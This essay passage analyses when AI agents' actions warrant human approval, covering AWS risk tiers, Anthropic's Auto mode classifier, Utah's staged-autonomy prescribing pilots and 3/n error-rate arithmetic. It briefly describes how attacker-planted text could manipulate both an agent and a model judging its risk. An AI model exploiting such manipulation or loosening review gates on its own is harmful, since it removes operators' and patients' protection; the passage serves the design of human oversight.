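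| Notify | Medium risk | The agent acts and the operator knows about it | Changing a price |
| Approve | High risk or irreversible | A person approves first | Deleting an account |

Under the cost formula, the autonomous tier has a threshold of 0 percent and the approval tier has a threshold of 100 percent. Taken literally, these thresholds mean that an error costs no more than a review in the autonomous tier and has unlimited cost in the approval tier, but each assumption is rarely true.

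Tiers make more sense when the agent's confidence can't separate good actions from bad ones of the same type. The developer then knows only the average error rate for that type. With a perfect reviewer, the developer should require approval if that rate is above 1/R. AWS gives no error rates or costs, so its tiers don't imply a particular ratio until a developer supplies those numbers.

A second guide, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, suggests a baseline that is stricter in places. Agents may read data freely, but a person should approve even low-risk changes, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need tighter approval. Under this baseline, a person would review the $40 kettle refund even at 99.9 percent confidence, so the shop would spend $5 on review to avoid an expected loss of 4 cents. The shop could avoid that expense by allowing refunds up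 to a set amount without review, which wouldn't rely on the agent's confidence.

AWS also advises against letting a language model make the final decision about how risky an action is if the model has read the same untrusted text as the agent, because an attacker could use that text to manipulate both. It recommends fixed rules, with a model's assessment as an optional addition that those rules check. Auto mode and Auto-review both depart from this advice by letting a model decide, although Anthropic's classifier doesn't read the untrusted text directly. This makes them more flexible than fixed rules. A fixed rule can block every deletion, but it can't easily determine whether "remove the test files you made" covers a particular file.

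AWS also recommends that reviewers give standing approval only to specific commands, not to every future command of the same type. If no reviewer answers in time, the request should go to someone else or end in a safe default, usually a block. Blocking suits a payment or a deletion, but it would be a bad default for the bakery's agent when the cold store fails at night.

### Autonomy in stages

The tiers stay the same however well the agent performs. Utah is testing a different approach, in which an AI system starts under full review and gets more freedom as it treats more patients.

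Nolla Health's system prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, which runs to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week. The pilot began in October 2026 and will last a year.

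The system is also restricted by type of action. It can choose only from approved topical treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne.

The 3/n rule gives the highest plausible error rate, at 95 percent confidence, after n cases with no errors. The last column shows the largest cost ratio at which that record would justify ending individual review. The table includes an earlier Utah pilot in which Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

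| Record | Cases without an error | Error rate could still be | Largest justified R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acne, after prior approval | 100 | 3% | 33 |
| Acne, after daily review | 500 | 0.6% | 167 |
| Renewals, after real-time review | 250 | 1.2% | 83 |
| Renewals, after later review | 1,250 | 0.24% | 417 |

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases. If they disagree with 4 percent, the chance of 100 cases without a disagreement is only about 2 percent. If every disagreement counts as an error, four in 100 cases would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 9 percent, and 20 in 500 would put it at about 6 percent. The true error rate may be much lower, because physicians can disagree about acne without either of them being wrong. ASCO AI in Oncology describes the stages only by numbers of patients, and mentions no error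 rate that the system has to meet before it moves to the next stage.

The second stage begins after 100 patients and takes as much of the physician's time as the first if the physician reads every prescription in the daily review. Its only benefit is that patients don't have to wait, and the risk is that a mistake reaches a patient before anyone corrects it. With an error rate of 3 percent, the change is worthwhile if a day or so on the wrong cream is less than 33 times as bad as the wait, which is probably true for most acne treatments.

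The third stage reduces what the company spends on physicians. The service starts at $4.99 a month, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, so having a physician review every prescription might cost more than the patient pays. Suppose a review costs $10. After 500 cases without an error, dropping the review is clearly justified only if the average error costs less than about $1,670. Mild skin irritation would cost much less than that.

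Limiting a prescribing system to skin treatments reduces the harm from a wrong prescription but not the harm from a missed cancer. Suppose the system mistakes skin cancer for acne in one patient in 10,000, and each mistake does $1 million of harm. The expected loss is $100 per patient, while a review that would catch the mistake costs $10. Yet there is a 95 percent chance that the first 500 patients would include no such case.

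These figures are not enough to calculate either pilot's actual cost ratio, which would also require the price of a physician's review, the harm from each kind of mistake and the share of mistakes that physicians catch. If physicians catch only half of the mistakes, the true error rates are double those in the table. A small weekly sample would also be slow to reveal rare mistakes.

Utah has at least made it harder for Nolla to ignore patients' losses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company's terms of service from excluding its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's output. Nolla may therefore have to pay for a patient's injury, whereas the marketplace that suspended an honest seller could leave her lost sales out of its accounts.

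Staged autonomy suits frequent, similar actions whose mistakes show up soon. By the 3/n rule, the shop could stop approving $40 refunds after 24 in a row without an error, which might take a day. Staged autonomy is a poor fit for a coding agent's commands, because 100 harmless commands in a row are weak evidence about one that deletes a database. The Doctronic pilot may have a milder version of this problem. If its first 250 patients were spread evenly over 50 drugs, physicians would have checked only five renewals of each.
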